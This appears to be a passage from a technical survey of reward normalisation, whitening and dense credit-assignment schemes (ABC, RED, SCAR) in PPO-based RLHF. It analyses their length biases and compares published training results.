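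*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes normalising constants that stay fixed throughout PPO. If the trainer instead keeps re-estimating the standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ falls from 2 to 1 as the responses become more alike, the effective KL coefficient halves. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested dividing by a running standard deviation and found similar training curves with and without it.

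Centring a terminal reward matters if the trainer replaces some scores with a fixed number. In the summarisation reproduction, a summary without an end-of-text token gets a score of −1. That is a heavy penalty if finished summaries average 4.8, but it would reward the model for not finishing if they averaged −3.

With a split, centring also changes individual shares. In the running example, the score is 2, the prompt-only score is 0 and the prefix scores are 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 2. If $\mu = 3$ and $\sigma = 2$, the normalised score is −0.5:

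| Split of the normalised score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Uniform | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| ABC | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| RED | 0.25 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| SCAR, two pieces | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.5 |

Chan and colleagues multiply the final score by attention weights that cannot be negative, so after centring, the sign of an ABC share depends only on whether the whole response beat the average. In a below-average response, every share is negative, and the third token receives the largest penalty even though it raised the prefix score by 2.

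RED's shares keep their signs because $\mu$ cancels when the program takes differences, provided it normalises every prefix score in the same way. If it normalised only the final score, the shares would be 0.5, −1, 2 and −2. They would still add up to −0.5, so the objective would be unchanged, but the potential would be on a different scale from the score and would predict it poorly. In SCAR, the empty response keeps its value of 0 while every other subset shifts, so each piece receives an equal part of the shift.

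Centring also changes the length bias of a uniform split. In the earlier two-ending example, a four-token response scored 2 and an eight-token response scored 1.5. The rewards-to-go at token 3 were 1 and 1.125, which favoured the worse ending. Subtracting a mean of 1.75 from both scores before splitting them changes the rewards-to-go to 0.125 and −0.1875, which favour the better ending.

However, the mean is usually taken over many prompts, some harder than others. Suppose the mean is 4, the short ending scores 1.5 and the long one scores 2. After centring, the rewards-to-go are −1.25 and −1.5, so the update favours the short ending, which is worse. A uniform split of centred scores therefore favours long responses on easy prompts and short ones on hard prompts. Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt would remove most of this difference.

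### Normalising the shares after the split

Subtracting a constant $c$ from every share lowers the return of a $T$-token response by $cT$. This penalises length if $c$ is positive and rewards it if $c$ is negative. For example, suppose the average share is 0.01 and we subtract it from every share. A 200-token response that scores 2 then has a total of 0, and a 400-token response that scores 3 has a total of −1, so training would favour the response with the lower score. At $\beta = 0.05$, subtracting 0.01 per token lowers the return as much as the KL penalty does when the log-ratio is 0.2 at every token.

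The critic can't remove this effect, just as it can't remove the length bias of a uniform split. If the next token decides whether the response ends soon or continues for another 100 tokens, the returns of the two choices differ by $100c$ whatever the critic predicts.

Dividing the shares by their own standard deviation keeps their signs and proportions but can make the KL penalty negligible. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and every response has 200 tokens, uniform shares have a standard deviation of 0.005. Dividing by 0.005 multiplies the score by 200, so a KL coefficient of 0.05 acts as 0.00025 would without the division.

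Normalising within each response is worse still, because it gives every response a return of zero, whatever its score. For example, the RED shares of 0.5, −1, 2 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0, −1.5, 1.5 and 0, which add up to zero.

Clipping can also control extreme rewards, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* recommends controlling instability at the reward level. If the trainer clips the score before splitting it, responses beyond the same limit receive equal scores, but each response's shares still add up to its clipped score. Clipping the shares instead changes their total by an amount that varies between responses. With a limit of 1, RED's shares become 0.5, −1, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1 instead of the original score of 2.

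### Normalising by position

Yin and colleagues ran into the problem of normalising dense rewards when using a reward model that scores each segment of a text. A new segment starts wherever the original language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. They trained the reward model on human preferences by comparing the average segment reward of two responses. PPO then maximises the sum of the segment rewards, minus the KL penalty.

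These rewards are learned rather than divided from a fixed score, so they don't have to add up to a particular total. Their zero point is also arbitrary, but it affects response length. Adding 1 to every segment reward raises both averages by 1 and leaves the reward model's loss unchanged, but it raises the sum for a 20-segment response by 20. The mean that the trainer subtracts therefore affects how much another segment adds to or takes away from the total reward.

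Yin and colleagues found that responses typically open with greeting-like phrases, which contribute little to the answer and get low rewards. Subtracting one overall mean makes those rewards strongly negative, and they argue that PPO then teaches the model to leave out necessary pleasantries. Their solution is to make the mean and standard deviation depend on the relative position $p = t/T$, where $t$ is the segment's number and $T$ is the number of segments in the response:

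$$\text{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,\qquad \text{Std}(p)=w_\sigma\log p+b_\sigma.$$

A regression that limits the influence of outliers fits the four coefficients to rewards from 60,000 sampled preference examples. Each segment's reward $r$ is then normalised as $(r-\text{Mean}(p))/\text{Std}(p)$. At the last segment, $p = 1$ and $\log p = 0$, so the mean is $b_\mu$ and the standard deviation is $b_\sigma$.

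They compared this normaliser with three simpler ones on a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure a model's win rate against a fixed model's answers, and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

| Normaliser | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard |
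|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64% | 24.10% | 2,446 | 29.9% |
| Global mean and deviation | 17.34% | 22.11% | 2,420 | 31.3% |
| Statistics of last segments | 20.30% | 24.72% | 2,551 | 29.2% |
| Position-aware | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% |

The model's length-controlled win rate was 18.89% before PPO, so training with the global normaliser lowered it slightly. The position-aware version's lead is much larger than the sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which is below two points, but the paper reports no repeat training runs. On Arena-Hard, the lead over the global normaliser is only 2.7 points.

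The comparison also changes the mean and the standard deviation together. Dividing by a different standard deviation at each position gives rewards at some positions more weight against the KL penalty, so the gain may not come only from treating greetings fairly. Testing a position-aware mean with a single standard deviation would separate the two effects.

Position-aware centring doesn't remove the length effect either. Summing the means over a response gives approximately

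$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Mean}(t/T)\approx(b_\mu-w_\mu)\,T+\tfrac{w_\mu}{2}\log(2\pi T),$$

which still grows almost in proportion to $T$. With invented coefficients of $w_\mu = 0.5$ and $b_\mu = 1$, it subtracts 6.0 from a 10-segment response and 11.2 from a 20-segment one. The method mainly changes where in the response the charge falls.

The relative position also depends on the response's final length. With the same coefficients, the mean for the second segment is 0.20 in a 10-segment response and −0.15 in a 20-segment one. The normalised reward of an early segment therefore depends on later text, which can bias the policy gradient as a whole-response split can. An implementation also needs a lower limit on $\text{Std}(p)$, because the formula can give a negative value near the start of a long response if $w_\sigma$ is positive.

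### Spreading a segment's reward over its tokens

After normalising, Yin and colleagues divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens. They compared this with paying the reward once, with zeros at the other tokens, and with repeating the full reward at every token:

| Reward within a segment | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard |
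|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Repeated in full | 26.34% | 23.48% | 1,795 | 23.0% |
| Paid once | 25.98% | 34.53% | 2,666 | 39.1% |

Splitting the reward evenly across tokens beats giving a single reward by five points on AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate, and by 7.65 to 7.45 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn dialogues. But the raw AlpacaEval win rates are identical, and the single reward leads by five points on Arena-Hard.

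Yin and colleagues found that the long texts in training typically contained some very negative segment rewards. They suggest that zeros dilute these rewards, so the model learns to write too much, and that repetition amplifies them, so it writes too little. Repetition does amplify rewards, because it multiplies each segment's total reward by the number of tokens in the segment, for example by 20 for a 20-token segment and by 2 for a two-token segment. This changes the objective and makes the KL penalty relatively weaker.

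Zeros can't dilute the return, though, because a single reward and an even split have the same total. If the difference in length isn't due to chance, it must come from how GAE and the critic handle the timing. Timing matters in the same way when splitting a fixed score, so two arrangements with the same total can still produce models that write at different lengths.

### Centring a potential by position

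Position also matters for RED, because reward models can score unfinished text very differently from finished text. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the reward models' outputs before the end-of-text token were almost always negative. For one summary ending in "leave me alone?", the prefix score was −4.87 after the first token, still −4.63 after "leave", and 0.65 after the end-of-text token. RED would give the last four tokens a combined reward of 5.28, mostly because the text was becoming complete.

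Normalising RED's shares by position directly would make the total depend on length. A safer method is to centre the potential before taking differences. Let $\bar\Phi_t$ be the average prefix score before token $t$ across many responses, and use

$$\Phi'(s_t)=\Phi(s_t)-\bar\Phi_t .$$

The position $t$ is the number of tokens from the start, so the prefix determines it and $\Phi'$ is still a valid potential. The last share is the centred final score minus $\Phi'(s_T)$.

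In the running example, suppose the average prefix scores before the four tokens are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the average final score is 1.5. Subtracting these averages gives centred potentials of 0, 0.3, −0.9 and 0.7 and a centred final score of 0.5. The shares are then 0.3, −1.2, 1.6 and −0.2, which add up to 0.5, the final score minus 1.5. Every response's total falls by the same 1.5, whatever its length.

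Centring would help most when the critic is untrained and $\lambda$ is below 1. In the summarisation example, the prefix scores are about 5 points too low. Without centring, they would make the model favour short endings until the critic corrected for them. No published comparison has tested the centred version.

### Reward whitening

Some PPO programs also normalise the token rewards after adding the KL penalties, which is called reward whitening. The function in OpenAI's 2019 code subtracts the batch mean, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the mean back if `shift_mean` is false. Hugging Face shows that the code sets `shift_mean` to false for rewards, although the accompanying text describes the setting the wrong way round. For instance, whitening the values 1.2 to 2.0 this way spreads them from 0.05 to 3.15 and keeps their mean at 1.6.

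Keeping the mean doesn't make whitening a simple change of scale. With mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_t=\frac{r_t-\bar r}{\sigma_r}+\bar r=\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\Big(r_t-\bar r\,(1-\sigma_r)\Big).$$

The factor $1/\sigma_r$ scales the score and the KL penalty equally, so it preserves their balance. But normalisation also subtracts $\bar r(1-\sigma_r)$ from each token's reward, and the size of this term depends on how the score is split across tokens. The table assumes 50-token responses that score 4, ignores the KL penalty, and uses invented standard deviations for the uniform and RED rewards.

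| Rewards | Standard deviation | Charge for ten extra tokens, in score points |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Uniform split | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| RED | 1.2 | −0.16 |

Whitening would thus penalise length about twice as much under a uniform split as under the terminal reward, and it would favour length under RED. A comparison of splits with reward whitening on would partly measure these length incentives.

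*The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* argues that the critic can absorb the added constant by learning roughly how many tokens remain. That works when the prefix determines the length, but not when the model could still produce either a short ending or a long one.

Summarisation experiments in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* fit the calculation. Reward whitening led to shorter summaries, which a GPT judge preferred less often. At matched lengths, models with and without whitening did about equally well. The experiments used the terminal reward and didn't test the cause, so the length penalty is only a plausible explanation.

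Reward whitening is now optional in TRL. Hugging Face lists it as off by default in the current PPO trainer, which is based on the summarisation reproduction. The GAE function in verl uses the token rewards unchanged and whitens only the advantages.

### Advantage whitening

Advantage whitening subtracts the mean and doesn't add it back:

$$\tilde A_t=\frac{\hat A_t-\mu_A}{\sigma_A},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation over the response tokens in a batch. By this stage GAE has already combined the score and the KL penalties, so whitening rescales both together. It therefore cannot undo an earlier change in their balance, such as dividing only the score by $\sigma$. In verl, the program computes the critic's targets before this step, so they stay in the units of the reward.

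Subtracting a constant from every advantage is much safer than subtracting it from every reward. Each advantage multiplies only its own token's gradient, so a fixed constant acts as a baseline and creates no length penalty on average. This holds when the loss is summed over all tokens in the batch. If the trainer divides each response's loss by the response's length, the weight on an early token depends on the final length, and the constant no longer cancels.

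*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that whitening still changes the exact gradient direction, and that the mean and standard deviation are noisy when computed from small minibatches. The critic-free method in *REINFORCE++* (2025) computes them over the whole batch, typically 1,024 samples or more, so they are nearly constant. It also subtracts the KL penalties before normalising.

Whitening can make a uniform split noisier while the critic is untrained. If every response in the batch had the running example's uniform rewards-to-go of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the critic output a constant, the whitened advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update would raise the probability of the early tokens and lower that of the late ones only because of their positions. These effects cancel on average over many samples, and they disappear once the critic has learned how the remaining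 reward falls along the response.

A method that trains the policy and value function with a single loss has no separate advantage to whiten. Brown and colleagues raise this as an open problem for KLQ and suggest that a suitable form of whitening might significantly improve its results.

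## Mixing the split with the terminal score

When a trainer mixes a split with the terminal reward, the reward for token $t$ before the KL penalty is

$$r_t = m\,c_t + (1-m)\,R\,\mathbf{1}[t=T],$$

where the mixing weight $m$ runs from 0 (the terminal reward) to 1 (the pure split). The discount stays at $\gamma = 1$.

### What the mixing weight changes

GAE only adds and scales rewards, so for a given critic, the advantage at mixing weight $m$ is $m$ times the advantage under the pure split plus $1-m$ times the advantage under the terminal reward.

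With a prefix-based split, each token before the last receives $m\Phi(s_{t+1}) - m\Phi(s_t)$, and the last receives

$$m\big(R-\Phi(s_T)\big) + (1-m)R = R - m\Phi(s_T).$$

A pure split with the potential $m\Phi$ would give exactly these rewards. Mixing therefore replaces $V + \Phi$ with $V + m\Phi$ in the identity that rewrites a split as a change of critic.

With a whole-response split, the weight on token $t$ at $\lambda = 1$, before subtracting the critic's forecast, is

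$$(1 - m f_t)\,R,$$

where $f_t$ is the fraction of the score that the pure split would already have paid. In the running example, with a score of 2 and $m = 0.5$:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED: token rewards | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| RED: reward-to-go | 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.25 | |
| ABC: token rewards | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2 |
| ABC: reward-to-go | 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | |

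Each of RED's rewards-to-go is the score minus half of the corresponding prefix score. ABC's rewards-to-go are the score multiplied by 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.55, compared with 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 under the pure split.

If the shares all have the same sign as the score, the multiplier can't fall below $1-m$. This lower bound also limits how far a whole-response split shifts the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. In the earlier 200-token example with uniform shares, setting $m = 0.8$ lowers the effective KL coefficient at the last token from 10 to 0.25.

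The same $m$ can move very different amounts of reward away from the last token, because some splits already give that token much of the score. If a split gives the last token half of the score, then at $m = 0.8$ it receives 60% of the score after mixing, compared with about 20% for a uniform split of a long response.

### Adding the shares to the full score

The first formula of Chan and colleagues adds the shares to the full terminal reward. In the running example, this gives 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.2, a total of 4. Each value is twice the mixed reward at $m = 0.5$.

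Doubling every score doesn't change which response scores best. But the KL penalty doesn't double with it, and

$$2R - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\Big(R - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),$$

so the additive version acts like a run with half the KL coefficient. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 points of score then multiplies a response's relative probability under the best policy by 7.4 instead of 2.7.

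Comparing the additive version with the terminal reward would therefore test two changes at once, the split and a weaker KL penalty. An adaptive KL controller would partly offset the weaker penalty by raising $\beta$, but a fixed coefficient would not. Chan and colleagues held the total reward constant, so their published results don't have this problem.

*RREDCoT*, a method for dividing reward among the segments of a reasoning model's answer, explicitly requires the return to stay unchanged. *RREDCoT* (2026) also points out that several GRPO variants reweight tokens without meeting its conditions and so change the optimal policy.

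### The guarantee at m = 1

Chan and colleagues say their proof that the optimal policy is unchanged holds for the mixed reward only if $m$ is not 1. They treat $(1-m)R$ at the last token as a scaled-down original reward and the attention shares as a shaping reward added to it. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policy, but at $m = 1$ the constant is zero, so none of the original reward remains and the proof doesn't apply.

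The returns show no such break. ABC's attention weights add up to 1 over the response, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = mR\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t + (1-m)R = R$$

for every $m$, including 1. The return therefore matches that of the terminal reward, and the same policies are optimal.

The difficulty comes from how the proof divides up the reward. A shaping reward in the sense of Ng, Harada and Russell changes the return only by a constant that the policy can't influence, whereas ABC's shares add $mR$. We can get the same token rewards by keeping the terminal reward at full size, adding the shares $m\alpha_t R$, and subtracting $mR$ at the last token. The added part then sums to zero, and $m = 1$ is no longer a special case.

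*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which trains agents to hold conversations whose outcomes a program can check, sets up its rewards this way. Its potential is zero at the start and end of each conversation. Every turn receives the change in potential, and the last turn receives the outcome reward minus the credit already given. Cao and colleagues' proof for SCAR compares total returns and also covers every mixing weight from 0 to 1.

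ABC at $m = 1$ still warrants caution, but for a different reason than the one Chan and colleagues give. Because the returns are equal, the objective stays the same, but a whole-response split biases PPO's gradient estimate. The bias is proportional to $m$, so it is largest for the pure split.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) overlooks this distinction when it concludes that any policy gradient algorithm will reach the original optimum with its Shapley rewards. Its supporting lemma covers only an estimate that weights each action by that action's own Shapley value, whereas PPO at $\lambda = 1$ weights each token by the sum of its own share and all later shares.

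### Values that worked in experiments

Two of the three papers varied $m$ and published the results:

| Method | Mixing weights used | Published sweep |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 to 1 on film reviews | Reward rises with $m$, highest at 1 |
| RED | 1, except 0.5 for summarisation with LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 | Reward rises with $m$, highest at 1 (question answering) |
| SCAR | 0.8 for film reviews and dialogue, 1 for summarisation | None |

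Chan and colleagues swept $m$ with GPT-2, using ten random seeds per value. The average reward rose steadily with $m$, and every value above 0.1 gave a statistically significant improvement over the terminal reward. This is good evidence that a stronger split helped on that task. The steady rise is also consistent with the algebra, because each increase in $m$ moves the advantages a little further from their values under the terminal reward towards their values under the full split. However, the adaptive KL coefficient may have differed between values of $m$.

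Li and colleagues varied $m$ for RED on their question-answering data with a LLaMA model, and results improved overall as $m$ rose from 0 to 1. A larger $m$ makes the rewards denser but also increases the prompt-only offset, so the sweep doesn't separate the two effects. In their separate test, removing that offset lowered the final score.

They warn that the effect of $m$ differs between tasks and finding a good value takes several experiments. Their choice of 0.5 for summarisation with the two newer models supports this, although they published the sweep only for question answering. One possible explanation is that summarisation reward models can score unfinished text far too low, as in the reproduction of OpenAI's project, and halving $m$ halves the effect of such errors on the advantages.

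We can't infer much about other splits from either sweep. On the same question-answering data, ABC with a LLaMA model did worse than the terminal reward, so the best weight for attention shares might well have been small.

### Learning the weights

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, let a search program choose the mixture. They combine the terminal reward with up to three splits. One uses attention, one uses Shapley values (computed with a method called SHAP), and one uses LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the reward model's scores for partly masked versions of the text. The reward is

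$$r_t = w_0 R\,\mathbf{1}[t=T] + \sum_j w_j\, c_t^{(j)}, \qquad w_0 + \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where $c_t^{(j)}$ is token $t$'s share under split $j$. Each split adds up to the score, so the mixture does too. In the notation above, $m = 1 - w_0$.

Before mixing, a softmax makes each split's token values positive and scales them to add up to 1, and the results are multiplied by the score. With a score of 2, values of 0.5, −1, 2 and 0.5 become shares of about 0.30, 0.07, 1.34 and 0.30. The second token's negative contribution becomes a small positive reward. Losing negative contributions gives up one of the main advantages of Shapley values over attention, and no choice of mixing weights can restore it.

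Bayesian optimisation tunes settings that take a lot of compute to test by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to pick the next setting to try. Koo and colleagues ran 25 trials, spreading the first five over the possible weights and using the statistical model to choose the rest. In each trial, they trained the language model with PPO on 80 samples and recorded its average score on validation prompts. They then used the best weights in a full PPO run.

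For comparison, they trained with a fixed $m$ of 0.8, a value they attribute to Chan and colleagues. The average test scores from the reward models were:

| Splits in the mixture | Weights | Helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (terminal reward) | | 5.94 | 4.35 |
| SHAP | Fixed | 5.91 | 4.46 |
| SHAP | Learned | 5.99 | 4.37 |
| LIME | Fixed | 5.86 | 4.46 |
| LIME | Learned | 6.26 | 4.37 |
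| SHAP and LIME | Learned | 6.58 | 4.51 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention | Learned | 5.74 | 4.44 |

With a single split, learning the weight raised the score on one dataset and lowered it on the other. The mixture of SHAP and LIME did best on both datasets, but adding attention made both scores worse. A search that worked well could have given attention a weight of zero, and Koo and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not have explored enough.

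A more basic weakness is that the trials do not all start from the same model. When one sets a new record, later trials continue from its model. A late trial can therefore score well because its model has trained for longer, whatever weights it uses. The weights that improve the model quickly over 80 samples also may not give the best model at the end of training. A single split has only one number to choose, $m$, and a few full runs at different values would test it more directly.

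### Mixing as a hedge

In practice, $m$ is most useful for limiting the damage from a split that may be poor. How well this works depends on the kind of split and on $\lambda$.

For a prefix-based split at $\lambda = 1$ with an untrained critic, the risk is noise. The variance of the weights at a given position is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R - m\Phi) = \operatorname{Var}(R) + m^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi) - 2m\operatorname{Cov}(R,\Phi),$$

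which is smallest at

$$m^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,\Phi)}{\operatorname{Var}(\Phi)}.$$

This is the slope of the regression line that predicts the final score from the prefix score. If both scores have variance 1, the slope equals their correlation:

| Correlation | Variance at $m = 0$ | At $m = 0.5$ | At $m = 1$ | At the best $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
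| 0.2 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.60 | 0.96 |

An even mix gives most of the benefit of a good potential and does little harm if the potential is bad. A trainer can also estimate the slope before PPO starts by sampling responses and comparing their prefix scores with their final scores. The slope will usually differ by position, and $m$ may too. Because the prefix determines the position, $m_t\Phi(s_t)$ is still a valid potential, provided the program multiplies by $m_t$ before taking differences.

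Mixing protects less against a wrong split when $\lambda$ is below 1. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.95$, where the prefix score wrongly fell after the better of two tokens, an even mix reduces that token's expected disadvantage from 0.50 to 0.25. The sign is still wrong because almost none of the terminal reward reaches back 150 steps. Only an $m$ below about 0.001 would reverse the sign. Correcting the error takes a better critic or a higher $\lambda$.

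For a whole-response split, lowering $m$ can correct the direction of the update at $\lambda = 1$. In the two-ending example, uniform shares give rewards-to-go at token 3 of $2 - m$ for the short response and $1.5 - 0.375m$ for the long one. The update favors the short response, which is better, if $m$ is below 0.8, and the long one if $m$ is above 0.8. This threshold depends on the lengths and scores, so 0.8 is not a safe value in general.

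*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) applies a similar mix to advantages instead of rewards. It multiplies each token's advantage by $(1-b) + b\,q_t/\bar q$, where $q_t$ is the token's relevance, $\bar q$ the average relevance in the response and $b$ the mixing weight. At $b = 0.5$, a token with twice the average relevance gets a multiplier of 1.5 and a token with zero relevance gets 0.5. The method starts with $b = 0$ and raises it early in training.

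For a whole-response split of the reward, the opposite schedule makes more sense. A high $m$ helps most at the start, when the critic is poor and early tokens would otherwise get little signal. Lowering $m$ to zero later removes the bias before the policy settles. The change would have to be gradual, because the critic's target depends on $m$ and each reduction makes its predictions slightly out of date. None of the ABC, RED and SCAR experiments varied $m$ during a run.

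## What the training comparisons show

The ABC, RED and SCAR papers each compared their split with the terminal reward under PPO, and each found its own split did best. But their results differ on how well ABC and uniform shares work, and most of their scores come from the same reward model used to train the language model.

### Scores from the reward model

Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to answer single-turn requests. The table gives the average score over the whole of training, with 95% confidence intervals:

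| Task | Terminal reward | Uniform | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

A training average measures how fast a method learns as well as how good the final model is. On film reviews, where the curves average ten runs, ABC matched the terminal reward's best score in less than half the steps. On summaries, the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. On dialogue, splitting the reward evenly across tokens accounts for 0.66 of ABC's 0.77 lead, which suggests that most of the gain came from giving the reward earlier and little from the attention weights.

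The film review results are better evidence for the attention weights, because uniform shares did worse than the terminal reward there. Chan and colleagues also tried taking the weights from the language model being trained instead of the reward model. Those runs scored slightly above uniform shares and about level with the terminal reward, so the reward model's attention seems to have carried useful information about which tokens mattered on this task.

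Li and colleagues used three base models on two datasets: Nectar, a collection of chat questions, and TL;DR, the same kind of Reddit summaries. These are average scores on the test sets:

| Data and model | Before PPO | Terminal reward | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA-7B | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3-8B | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B | −1.014 | 4.155 | – | 4.504 |
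| TL;DR, LLaMA-7B | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3-8B | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-7B | −3.022 | 0.623 | – | 1.668 |

RED scored highest in every comparison, but its lead over the terminal reward ranges from 2.02 points to 0.004. Each result is a single number with no reported spread across runs, so the smallest leads are weak evidence that RED is better.

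A third task used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. In one version, PPO maximised half the difference between the two scores. RED raised this quantity from 0.50 to 0.65 with LLaMA-7B but lowered it from 7.66 to 7.50 with LLaMA3-8B, which became less harmful but also less helpful.

Cao and colleagues reused the ABC code for film reviews and dialogue. They had difficulty reproducing the ABC paper's summarisation results, so for that task they switched to another codebase and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their test scores average five seeds:

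| Task | Terminal reward | Uniform | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR also scored above ABC on all three tasks. Some of the spreads look too small, because separate PPO runs rarely agree to two decimal places. A spread of 0.00 may come from evaluating one model repeatedly, which would not measure how much training runs vary.

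SCAR's advantage requires extra computation. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when SCAR split the text into tokens and 7 when it split the text into phrases. In a plot with one run per method, the phrase version earned more reward than the other methods in the same GPU time, while the token version earned less than ABC.

### Why the papers disagree about ABC

ABC outperformed the terminal reward in the paper that introduced it, but did worse in all four of Li and colleagues' comparisons. Those four losses are unlikely to be chance, although the runs share code, so one mistake could have affected them all.

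Lambda is an unlikely cause, because Li and colleagues used 0.95 and Chan and colleagues probably did too. Response length is also an unlikely cause. Splitting the reward should help most on long responses, but ABC lost by the most on Nectar questions, whose answers can exceed 1,000 tokens.

The sign of the score can't be the main explanation, although it fits some of the results. ABC's shares all have the same sign as the score, and LLaMA-7B started at −1.845 on Nectar, so a typical early response received a penalty at every token. In the ABC paper, average scores were well above zero. But LLaMA3-8B started at 2.513 on Nectar, and ABC left it at 2.482, no better than before training. On TL;DR, the same model started slightly below zero, and ABC's result was close to that of the terminal reward.

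A weak baseline could also make splitting the reward across tokens look better than it is. Chan and colleagues did no extensive tuning, and they used small batches, which make updates from the terminal reward noisy. However, ABC's lead was smallest on summaries, where they used their smallest batch (four responses).

The critic may explain part of the difference. Chan and colleagues used a value head, an extra output layer that normally starts untrained, so training with the terminal reward began with a poor critic. If Li and colleagues copied their critic from the reward model, it suited the terminal reward from the start but was wrong for ABC. Near the end of a response that scores 3, for example, a copied critic would predict about 3, when only 0.3 of ABC's reward might remain. RED would have started with a similar mismatch, though, and it still performed best.

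The remaining possible explanation is the attention pattern, which differs between reward models. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't capture what determined the score. But if the weights only fell on the last few tokens, ABC would behave much like the terminal reward, and it did much worse. This suggests that either the updates are biased or the shares don't add up to the score. Logging the shares for one batch would show whether they add up, and comparing the attention patterns of the two papers' reward models would help test whether the updates are biased.

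Later comparisons indirectly put ABC slightly ahead of the terminal reward, since other methods beat ABC by smaller margins. In Cao and colleagues' tests with language models as judges, SCAR won 61.2% of summary comparisons against the terminal reward and 60.3% against ABC. On dialogue, it won 56.3% and 54.9%, respectively. *S2T-RLHF* also had a wider lead over the terminal reward than over ABC.

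### Uniform shares

In the ABC paper, uniform shares hurt results on film reviews and improved them on dialogue. The SCAR paper found the opposite on both tasks, although it used the same code for them.

The dialogue results can both be right, because Chan and colleagues averaged over training, which favours a method that learns quickly at first, while Cao and colleagues measured the final model. Cao and colleagues also allowed dialogue responses of 8 to 256 tokens, so the length bias of uniform shares could have had a large effect. A policy trained with a uniform split could therefore improve faster early on than one trained with the terminal reward and still end up worse. Plotting both methods on one set of runs would show whether the curves cross.

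On film reviews, Cao and colleagues restricted responses to between 16 and 24 tokens, so the length bias had little effect. The spread of 0.86 for the terminal reward suggests that some runs with that reward went badly, and uniform shares may have done better by avoiding those failures. That would match the greater stability of uniform shares in the ABC length experiment, but it doesn't explain why they did worse in the main ABC film-review runs. Those runs used batches of 16 responses instead of 128, but neither paper tested whether batch size matters.

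### Prefix scores and differences between them

RED applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text and improves on the terminal reward. Yin and colleagues also gave an ordinary reward model the job of scoring parts of a response, and the result was a much worse model. Their experiment compared rewards at several levels of detail, training a separate reward model for each level. The base model was again Phi-3:

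| Rewards used in PPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO | 18.89% | 1,473 | 25.1% |
| Whole response (terminal reward) | 27.05% | 2,164 | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 2,626 | 32.8% |
| Segment | 31.05% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Token | 27.82% | 1,940 | 27.2% |
| Segment reward model, average paid at the end | 27.15% | 2,079 | 30.9% |
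| Ordinary reward model, applied to each segment | 14.39% | 691 | 11.1% |

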